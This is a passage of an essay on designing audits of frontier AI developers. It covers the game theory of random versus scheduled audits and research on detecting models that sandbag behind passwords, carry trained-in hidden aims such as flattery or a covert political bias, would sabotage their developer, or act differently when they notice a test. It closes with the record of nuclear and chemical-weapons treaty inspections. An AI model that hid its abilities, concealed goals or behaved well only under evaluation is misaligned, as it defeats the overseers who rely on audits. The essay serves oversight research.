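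Delegation is another way to make the promise credible. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that, for income tax, a government that hands audit policy to a manager can do as well as one that fully binds itself. The manager's incentives are simple and depend only on totals that the public can observe. A government that keeps the decision and commits itself to those same totals does worse. This supports having an authorizer outside the regulator's budget process, judged partly on whether it carried out the announced number of deep audits.

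### Fixed budgets and fixed dates

Random audits deter much less if developers can tell when the auditors have used up their audits. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Von Stengel's later version of the problem has an exact solution that shows this difficulty.

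Suppose a developer will release four models this year, the regulator can do only one deep audit, and the developer can see whether an audit has happened. With the same gain of 2 and loss of 8, the regulator should audit each of the first three releases with a probability of 1/8 and the last with a probability of 5/8. The developer obeys at first, even though 1/8 is below 20 percent, because it loses nothing by waiting to see whether the regulator uses up its audit. The regulator has a 3/8 chance of doing so before the last release, in which case the developer can violate without risk.

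A separate 20 percent draw for each release avoids this. Every release faces the same chance of an audit, so the draw deters violations all year, and it takes an average of only 0.8 audits a year instead of one. The drawback is an uneven workload, with no deep audits in 41 percent of years and two or more in 18 percent. A regulator overseeing six developers could smooth this out by sharing auditors between them. Von Stengel also suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, using a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number.

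Predictable dates cause similar trouble. US nursing homes rarely know the exact day of an inspection, but the timing often follows a pattern. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same cycle. AI developers could also prepare for a known audit date, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may let them curate documents or influence staff behaviour. It also notes that a review triggered by an event would depend on the developer reporting the event, and that the developer and evaluators could then disagree about whether it justified a review. Random spot checks avoid both problems because no event has to trigger them.

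Fixed inspection dates are sometimes better than random ones. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects firms whose income depends on their reputation for quality. Random inspections are the cheapest way to keep firms working hard, but periodic reviews are better if the regulator mainly wants information, because a random inspection may come when there is little new to learn. If both goals matter, each firm is exempt for a period after an inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate that doesn't depend on how long they have waited.

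An AI version of the inspection holiday could exempt a developer from random deep audits for a few months after one, though triggers would still apply. The exemption would have to be short because an AI company can change its training methods in weeks. The economists' model can allow a holiday because quality changes slowly, so carelessness during the holiday is likely to show up at a later inspection.

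The best timing for inspections also depends on how misconduct affects a project. If carelessness mainly raises the chance of a disaster that would end the project, a company may discount a punishment that is a year away, so some chance of an early inspection matters. If laziness mainly delays a breakthrough, the project lasts longer, the company gives more weight to a distant inspection, and inspecting on a fixed date can cost less than inspecting at random. Safety work at an AI company looks more like the first case.

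Voluntary disclosure can also change the best inspection schedule. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study a firm that can slip out of compliance and report it voluntarily. The regulator does best by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while the firm admits that it is not complying, because they would only reveal what the firm has already reported. Similarly, an AI developer that disclosed a failed safeguard could skip the deep audit meant to find it, but someone would still need to check the repair.

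### Using a developer's record

The threat of future audits can substitute for a large fine. Suppose the law caps the fine at 2, the same as the gain from violating, and a developer that is caught also loses the gain. Auditors would then have to catch half of all violators to deter violations. Now suppose a developer found in violation also gets a deep audit of each of its next eight models, and each audit costs it 1 in delay and staff time. It would have had 1.6 of those audits anyway at the ordinary 20 percent rate, so the rule adds 6.4 to the punishment, for a total of 8.4. The detection rate needed falls from 50 percent to about 19 percent.

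Varas and colleagues mention that a regulator could punish a non-compliant firm by inspecting it more, but they leave this out of their main model. They expect that such punishments would make random timing less necessary, because the firm would have more reason to comply.

Eight models take about two years at four models a year, and a company that expects to lose the race within months won't care much about audits in its second year. The rule should also require a proven violation, because a rule based on triggers alone would sometimes punish a clean developer. Any harm a deep audit does to a company's reputation would add to the deterrent, but it would also affect developers picked by a false alarm or a lottery.

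Deep audits can also look for past violations. Under the mixed policy, a developer that evades the trigger gains 1 on average from each violation. If auditors could find earlier violations in old training records, and the penalty took back the gains from them, a developer with five undetected violations would have 10 more to lose, and a sixth would no longer be worth the risk. Random audits at 10 percent would then limit repeated violations but not deter a first one.

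The regulator can also reward developers whose deep audits come back clean, for instance with a faster review of their next release. If the reward is worth 2 to a developer, the random audit rate needed falls from 20 percent to about 17 percent. The reward also makes random selection easier for an honest company to accept.

A company's history matters in a different way when its circumstances change and only the company knows. *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2011) considers taxpayers who start with low incomes, may move permanently to high ones, and can keep reporting the low figure. A developer whose models acquire a dangerous skill could likewise keep filing last year's reassuring description. A long run of unchanged reports is then weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the developer would gain from repeating the same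 report even after it stopped being true.

### How well the game fits AI developers

The regulator doesn't know b, the developer's gain from skipping a safeguard. A developer racing a competitor might gain 10 instead of 2, and auditors would then have to catch 56 percent of violators instead of 20 percent to deter it. If the regulator sets the audit rate for the largest plausible gain, it will audit cautious companies far more than necessary.

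Penalties may also be too small for triggered audits alone to deter violations. Suppose a violation carried the EU's maximum fine for refusing an evaluation, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and releasing a model two months early was worth 5 percent. Auditors would have to catch 62.5 percent of violators. If the trigger fired for only half of them, the regulator would have to deep-audit every triggered case and a quarter of the models that didn't set off the trigger. About a third of compliant developers would then get a deep audit. Weak penalties are therefore a reason for random audits even if nobody can evade the tests. Under a voluntary scheme, the penalty may be little more than bad publicity.

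Deep audits will also miss some violations. If an audit finds only half of the violations present, the regulator needs twice as many audits for the same deterrence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 percent of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of finding a given fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three yearly audits. The book recommends improving the detection rate, or choosing the controls better, before hiring more auditors.

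The three-year figure assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault, but a model that recognises one deep audit will probably recognise the next. If deep audits could never detect a fifth of faults, instead of missing each fault a fifth of the time, the chance of detection over three years would fall to about 63 percent, and no number of audits could raise it above 80 percent.

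The assumption that fits worst is that the developer knows about the violation. In the imagined audit, training had taught the model to hold back, possibly without anyone intending it. The threat of detection can only make a company more careful about violations it doesn't know about. Suppose careful testing cuts the chance of a hidden flaw from 30 to 5 percent. With a 20 percent chance of detection and a loss of 8 if caught, the company saves 0.25 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.4 on average, so it will pay for the extra testing only if it costs less than that.

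Varas and colleagues say that their results also hold for firms that can't observe their own quality, because the inspections work by encouraging effort. But if a developer is already trying hard and can't see the flaw, a deep audit is useful mainly for what it finds, and by their reasoning regular reviews suit that purpose better than random ones.

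## Experiments on what deeper access to a model reveals

The calculations so far assumed that routine tests catch 80 or 40 percent of problems and, mostly, that a deep audit recognises every problem it encounters. Researchers have started to measure such rates by planting a flaw in a model, or choosing a model whose flaw they already know, and counting how often testers with different levels of access find it.

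Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, but *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) points out that they gave no concrete method for a white-box audit. Later experiments strongly support their argument for fine-tuning access, but the evidence for tools that read a model's internal activity is much weaker.

### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

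In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods that are supposed to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a model. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model made by Meta, which correctly answered 70 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject. They tested the methods on 65 altered versions of this model, then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, as a black-box tester could, and six changed the model's weights or activations.

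After removal, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24 and 32 percent, about what guessing would give. The most effective prompts raised the score to 39 percent at most. Changing the models themselves brought seven of the eight back to between 57 and 71 percent. The eighth reached only 36 percent, but the removal had damaged it so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. A black-box auditor would have concluded that the knowledge was largely gone from all eight.

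Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompts on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also tried prompts that it kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 versions. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a clever user might later get out of a model, though the estimate was too low in five cases. It took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, so the models probably didn't learn the biology from scratch. The experiment included no models that had never known the material, so it did not measure a false alarm rate.

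*TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many such attacks in one toolkit, so auditors could run the same ones on every model.

### Recognising a model that holds back

The UK institute has also tested whether auditors can tell a model that hides a skill from one that lacks it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let a referee confirm they had the skill. The other three were harmless, though two of these had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

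A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperformers. It first had 160 hours of working time to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It then had 80 more hours, when it could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked solutions. Nobody told the team how it had done in the first phase. To win, it had to estimate at least a 90 percent chance of underperformance for each underperformer and at most a 50 percent chance for each harmless model, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

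| Model | What it was | Team's estimate without fine-tuning | Team's estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. It caught one of the two underperformers in each phase, but not the same one. It wrongly flagged all three of the other models in the first phase and two of them in the second.

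Fine-tuning revealed hidden ability whenever the researchers used the right task. After training on a single worked example, both underperforming models did at least as well on that task as they did with the password. But the team ran out of time before it could train any model on hacking exercises, the only tasks on which Oak underperformed. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no gain on the hacking exercises, and became less suspicious of Oak, which it had correctly suspected. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. A week-long audit with access to the weights may likewise miss a narrow problem if the auditors run out of time before training on the right task.

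Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions after one example, and so did an ordinary reference model on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly perfect scores because they could copy the winning moves. Oak gained almost three times the 13 points it had been hiding. A jump after fine-tuning therefore shows that a skill is within easy reach, but not that the model was concealing it. In the imagined audit, the rise from 31 to 58 percent established that the model could do the exercises, but the auditors still needed the engineer to explain the lower score.

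The false alarm on Yew is the most useful one for anyone writing a trigger. Yew was a copy of the small reference model, padded to look larger. The team expected better results from a model of that apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for evidence of concealment. A rule that escalates when a new model scores below its predecessor relies on a similar expectation about how well a model should perform.

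Probes did better than the team realised. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. Probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless habits and failed to pick out Oak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that probes work differently from model to model and carry over poorly to new kinds of deception.

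Taylor and colleagues had run an easier practice game first. Using only transcripts and prompts, the team caught one of the two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three harmless ones. Black-box methods can look adequate or useless depending on how hard the planted flaw is to find.

### Looking for a behaviour that nobody has named

Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task requires knowing which task to choose, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty or aim does not know in advance what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams found an objective that researchers had trained into a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an AI auditing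 agent identified all three models that would sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves.

These samples are tiny. Three catches out of three are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 29 percent, and no false alarms on two harmless models are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 84 percent.

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours into a bigger Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four ways, giving 56 models. The behaviours include flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent questions each model, makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

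With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. In each, a second AI model wrote many different prompts and the agent received all the answers. One tool had the audited model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the first words of its answer. Many commercial APIs don't allow some of these techniques, so a contract for black-box access may exclude the methods that worked best here.

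White-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool, which alters activations to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

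White-box tools helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features. The autoencoder helped because the agent could use features about AI governance to decide what to ask. However, two of the black-box tools each allowed the agent to find the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

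Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't measure a false alarm rate. An agent with ten guesses also has an easier job than an auditor who must decide whether anything is wrong. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor would probably find more.

### When reading the internals adds little

In AuditBench, part of the problem was that the agent often ignored useful tools or misread their output. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used every tool in the same fixed way so that they could compare the information each one provided. They trained 720 very small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some got no training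 in explaining. An AI tester saw ten of a model's decisions and then had to predict others.

| What the tester had | Truthful models | Models without explanations | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The ten decisions, plus the best gradient-based tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best when it told the truth and slightly hurt results when it didn't. The gradient-based tool helped in every case, by about 4 to 6 points, because it picked out the facts that changed the decision. Other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. When only three example decisions were available, the best tool's advantage grew to about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. White-box access is thus most useful when an auditor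 has little other evidence and can't trust what the model says, as in many cases that would reach a deep tier.

Planted flaws may make white-box tools look better than they are, because narrow training can leave traces that are easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?*. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Giving the agent any of three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, though the same kinds of tools had helped in tests with planted behaviours. The tools influenced its predictions, but they missed the cause or misled the agent often enough to cancel out their successes.

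Simple experiments with prompts could explain such behaviours. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the output range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. A full investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2 in API fees. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent run such experiments during the tool comparison, because they would have given it the answer. A real auditor could run them, and might learn more about a strange result from a day of editing prompts than from a week of studying activations.

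Researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme worked on both AuditBench and the study of unplanted behaviours, and a developer might welcome the conclusion that outsiders don't need its weights. But Zhong and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, also found little benefit from most tools.

At least one result points the other way. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* describes a test for bias that changes a model's activations directly instead of rewording the prompt. The test often found substantial bias where the black-box test showed little, and a different set of black-box prompts then confirmed that the bias was real. Like fine-tuning, this method tests a model by changing it, whereas the tools that failed in Karvonen's test only read it.

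### Models that notice the test

The planted flaws in these experiments mostly didn't depend on whether the model noticed the test, but real flaws may. Developers publish some figures on test awareness in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Apollo Research reports that another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, did so in only 0.8 percent, but that Anthropic's analysis of its activations suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5 percent. The tests differ, so these figures don't show which model is more aware of being tested.

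If the 6.5 percent figure is right, an auditor who only searches transcripts for such remarks will miss most cases. But nobody has an independent way to check it. Anthropic relied partly on a tool that turns activations into text, and a similar tool, a natural language autoencoder, was one of the three that did not help Karvonen's agent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since built versions whose output contains fewer false claims, though they found that long training can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

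The clearest evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is the experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing the model's reasoning about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. With the limits used earlier, Wald's sequential test would escalate a model about 97 percent of the time if it misbehaved in 24.2 percent of scenes, but only about 60 percent of the time if it misbehaved in 13.2 percent.

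Other models may respond differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that researchers who directly raised or lowered test awareness found effects that varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on it and controlling that response are separate abilities, so a model that is good at spotting tests may still behave normally in them. However, OpenAI's training against covert behaviour also made its models more aware of their situation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

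Fixed benchmarks are especially easy for models to identify as tests. Li and colleagues found that, for some benchmarks, three frontier models estimated the average probability that a transcript was a test at above 83 percent. Routine audits that reuse the same public benchmarks every year are therefore poorly suited to finding a model that behaves well only in tests. The experiment on o3 required editing the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's similar experiments required changing activations, so an outside auditor would need more than black-box access to repeat either.

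### Catch rates for a trigger

A catch rate of 80 percent seems possible for problems that a model doesn't try to hide, though three saboteurs are weak evidence for it. The 40 percent used for test-aware models is the safer assumption for hidden problems. The AuditBench agent did slightly worse than that with ordinary chat, even though it had been told there was something to find.

The assumption that deep audits always recognise a problem seems too optimistic. Among the 200 audits, the weaker trigger escalated 4 problem models and 19 clean ones. If the deep tier performed like the UK institute's team with fine-tuning access, it would catch 2 of the 4 and wrongly flag about 13 of the 19. This estimate is too pessimistic because the other team built its models to provoke mistakes, and five models are too few to establish a rate. It is still a reason for deep audits to report what a model can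 do separately from whether it was hiding anything, since the first finding is much more reliable.

The results also suggest moving some deeper access into the routine tier. Auditors could briefly fine-tune every model on each dangerous skill they test, then score it. A model that held back would be less likely to pass, even if nobody suspected it. A large gain could trigger deeper access, but the threshold would have to be well above 10 points, since harmless models gained that much from one example. The deep tier would be for questions that fine-tuning can't answer, such as why a model behaves as it does.

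Most of the models with planted flaws were open models released in 2024, far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist fine-tuning better than one that only responds to a password. It might also be easier to catch, because it would have to work out when to hold back and could reveal this in its reasoning. Fine-tuning also needs correct examples to train on, which auditors can write for a hacking exercise but perhaps not for open-ended research.

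## The record of special and challenge inspections under arms treaties

A right to deeper access is useful only if someone uses it. Arms treaties have included such rights for decades, but inspectors and member states have rarely used them. The IAEA has carried out one special inspection, at the host country's request, and attempted one other. As far as the public record shows, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection.

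### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq accepted IAEA inspections through the 1980s while it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, but some of the secret work went on in other buildings there. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the agency looked for undeclared production at declared facilities but didn't check whether a country had undeclared material anywhere else.

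In the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* (January 1992), veteran inspector Leslie Thorne said that "the existing system was never designed to uncover the Iraqi situation". He also said that he would have been in serious trouble if he had hinted, before the war, that he was getting information from an intelligence agency. Inspectors were therefore not assigned to look for hidden sites and lacked the tips that might have led them there. The routine inspections worked as designed, and nothing triggered deeper access.

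After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council itself ordered deeper access. Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and declare all its nuclear weapons work. The Council told the IAEA to carry out on-site inspections, destroy or remove what it found, and plan long-term monitoring. Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's inspections until 2010, reviews this and seven other cases in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. He notes that the mandate went beyond Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement, and that the Council acted before the IAEA's Board had made any finding against Iraq.

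The first inspections, in May and June 1991, raised so many questions that Iraq had to amend its declaration, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board found it in breach. Years of routine visits had found nothing, but this finding came three and a half months after the Security Council ordered the inspections. Few inspectors work in a country that has just lost a war, however, and even these had to leave Iraq in December 1998. They returned in November 2002 and left again in March 2003, just before the US-led invasion.

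Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, proposed in December 1991 that the agency start using its power to make special inspections. The Board reaffirmed that power in 1992 but decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", Heinonen recalls in the 2010 Belfer Center article *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. He thinks people have misread this phrase. He argues that special inspections would be rare because most states cooperate, and that the Board didn't mean the agency should hold back when a state doesn't.

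The larger reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit more places without a formal dispute. None of the eight states in Heinonen's review had this protocol in force at the time of its breach.

### One invitation and one refusal

In May 1992 Romania told the IAEA that its former communist government had secretly separated plutonium in a laboratory in December 1985, and asked for a special inspection to verify this. The Board heard the case in June and passed it to the Security Council for information only. Heinonen writes that the affair made no headlines. The inspection did nobody political harm, because the government was exposing its predecessor's misconduct. The case therefore shows that the procedure works but gives little evidence of how a reluctant state would respond.

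North Korea was the real test of special inspections. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's chemists could check this because part of any batch of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio between the two shows roughly when the batch was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several different years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that North Korea said the process had left behind. According to Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the analysis suggested that the country had plutonium it hadn't declared.

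The inspectors wanted to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The IAEA later reported that officials had already visited one in September 1992 but needed samples from its below-ground level. North Korea had covered and landscaped the other that autumn. Blix raised both sites with the country's atomic energy minister at a meeting that began on 30 November. According to IAEA records, he was careful to call this a request for a visit under an earlier invitation, not a special inspection.

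When informal efforts to gain access to two sites in North Korea failed, Hans Blix, Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA Board declared access "essential and urgent" later that month, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. The formal procedure took 51 days from request to referral, and no inspector entered either site during that time.

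North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the spent fuel from its reactor without letting the IAEA apply its usual checks, which kept inspectors from reconstructing what the reactor had produced. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor but put off full compliance for years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009.

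The trigger worked in this case. It relied on physical evidence that the state couldn't easily fake, the agency tried a softer request first, and the authorizer decided within weeks. But the agency had no way to force a determined state to grant access or to preserve the evidence during the dispute. An AI regulator with legal power over a domestic company would be much better able to do both, but a treaty body inspecting an AI project that a government wanted to protect would not.

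### Syria and Iran

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria's Deir al-Zour province that it said was a nuclear reactor. Syria then levelled the site. The IAEA asked to visit, and in June 2008 its inspectors took samples that contained particles of processed uranium. They also asked to see other places that might be connected with the building, but Syria delayed the visits. Members of the IAEA's Board of Governors disagreed about how to respond.

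Heinonen publicly called for a special inspection in November 2010, shortly after leaving the agency. The agency never asked for one and kept writing letters and reports instead. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in breach on the grounds that the building was "very likely" a reactor. That October Syria offered access to the bombed site on certain conditions but wouldn't discuss the other sites, and the case then made no progress for 13 years.

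After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria's new authorities agreed to let inspectors into the suspected sites. In a letter of 17 July 2026, they also told the agency about a site that Syria had never declared, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*. Inspectors who went there in August had to break down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it already made into fuel rods. The Board closed the case on 9 September, nearly two decades after it began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026).

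The hidden fuel makes it harder to judge what a special inspection would have achieved. If Syria had admitted inspectors in 2010, they could have sampled the sites they already suspected, but they might not have thought to look behind those walls. If Syria had refused, the case would have reached the Security Council sooner, but the Council took no action when it received the case in 2011.

From 1991 Iran invited the IAEA to visit sites of the agency's choosing, but the two sides agreed beforehand on the timing, places and equipment, as the Washington Institute pointed out at the time. These visits missed a good deal. Public reports described undeclared nuclear facilities in 2002, but the agency's Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. In January 2020 the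 agency used the protocol, a softer power than a special inspection, to request access to two more sites, but Iran kept inspectors out until late that summer.

The agency had been investigating uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites since 2018. The Board found Iran in breach over them on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board then three times put off referring Iran to the UN Security Council. It approved the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto Security Council action, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

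Inspectors have returned to some undamaged Iranian sites, including the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but not to the bombed ones. They can't account for 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. On 13 November the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

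An AI developer in a dispute will similarly wonder who else would benefit from what the auditors see. If an auditor waits until then to ask for deep access, the developer will interpret the request in the most hostile way.

### How the eight breaches came to light

Heinonen's review covers every safeguards breach that the IAEA's head had reported to the Board by 2020. The table adds later developments in Syria and Iran.

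| Country | How the breach came to light | Special inspection | Referral to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Outside information | Not requested; the Council gave wider powers | 1991 |
| Romania | The new government reported it | Carried out at Romania's request | 1992, for information |
| North Korea | The IAEA's own inspections | Requested and refused | 1993 |
| Iran | Outside information | Not requested | 2006, and again in 2026 |
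| Libya | The government reported it | Not requested | 2004, for information |
| South Korea | The government reported it | Not requested | None |
| Egypt | The IAEA's review of its information | Not requested | None |
| Syria | Outside information | Not requested | 2011; case closed in 2026 |

The agency's standard procedures uncovered two of the eight cases. Governments confessed in three, and outsiders supplied the first evidence in the other three. The count leaves out small discrepancies that inspectors cleared up with a phone call, and breaches that nobody has found. Still, a tiered audit that escalated only on its own test results would rely on the kind of detection that uncovered a quarter of these cases, so auditors also need a way to receive tips from employees, cloud providers and users.

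South Korea reported its enrichment experiments in August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The protocol's broader duty to report revealed a breach that inspectors had missed, without anyone having accused South Korea of anything.

### Challenge inspections that nobody has demanded

A state accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention can't lawfully refuse a challenge inspection, and the treaty's voting rule favours going ahead. Yet no challenge inspection has taken place since the treaty took effect in 1997, which suggests that fear of refusal or of hostile votes isn't all that holds inspections back. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection.

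The best occasion to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have come in April 2018, when a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined what a request would involve and called it "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging the convention's members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections".

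Members mostly let the treaty's own staff investigate. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can set up a fact-finding mission on his or her own authority after serious allegations of chemical weapons use, without a formal accusation from a member (International Peace Institute, 2017). Such teams worked in Syria for years, and in 2020 a separate OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

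This is a considerable achievement, but it came three years after the attacks and concerned weapons that had already hurt people. A challenge inspection is partly meant to find a hidden stockpile before anyone uses it, which neither fact-finding missions nor routine visits do. War on the Rocks notes that the OPCW normally checks whether a state's declaration is consistent and doesn't "look for non-compliance" as such, which caused difficulties in Syria.

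After the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to collect and test samples on British soil. They confirmed the identity of the poison without inspecting Russia. Similarly, if a rival's model attacked an AI company's product, the company could give auditors its own logs.

The managed-access rules that protect a host's secrets have been rehearsed but never used in a real challenge inspection. Before countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites and concluded that hosts could usually protect their secrets while still letting inspectors check a specific suspicion. The treaty's list of permitted measures reflects such work. For instance, a host may let inspectors pick a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and may limit chemical analysis to testing whether particular banned substances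 are present. The OPCW has since staged mock challenge inspections with member states that volunteered.

These exercises are better evidence about protecting secrets than about detecting violations, because volunteer hosts are testing whether visitors can see too much, and nobody has a real weapon to smuggle out. The restricted analysis carries over well to AI. An auditor could run a tool inside the developer's systems that reports only whether the model has a certain skill. This would protect the training method but also hide anything the auditor didn't think to ask about.

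### Inspections that accuse nobody

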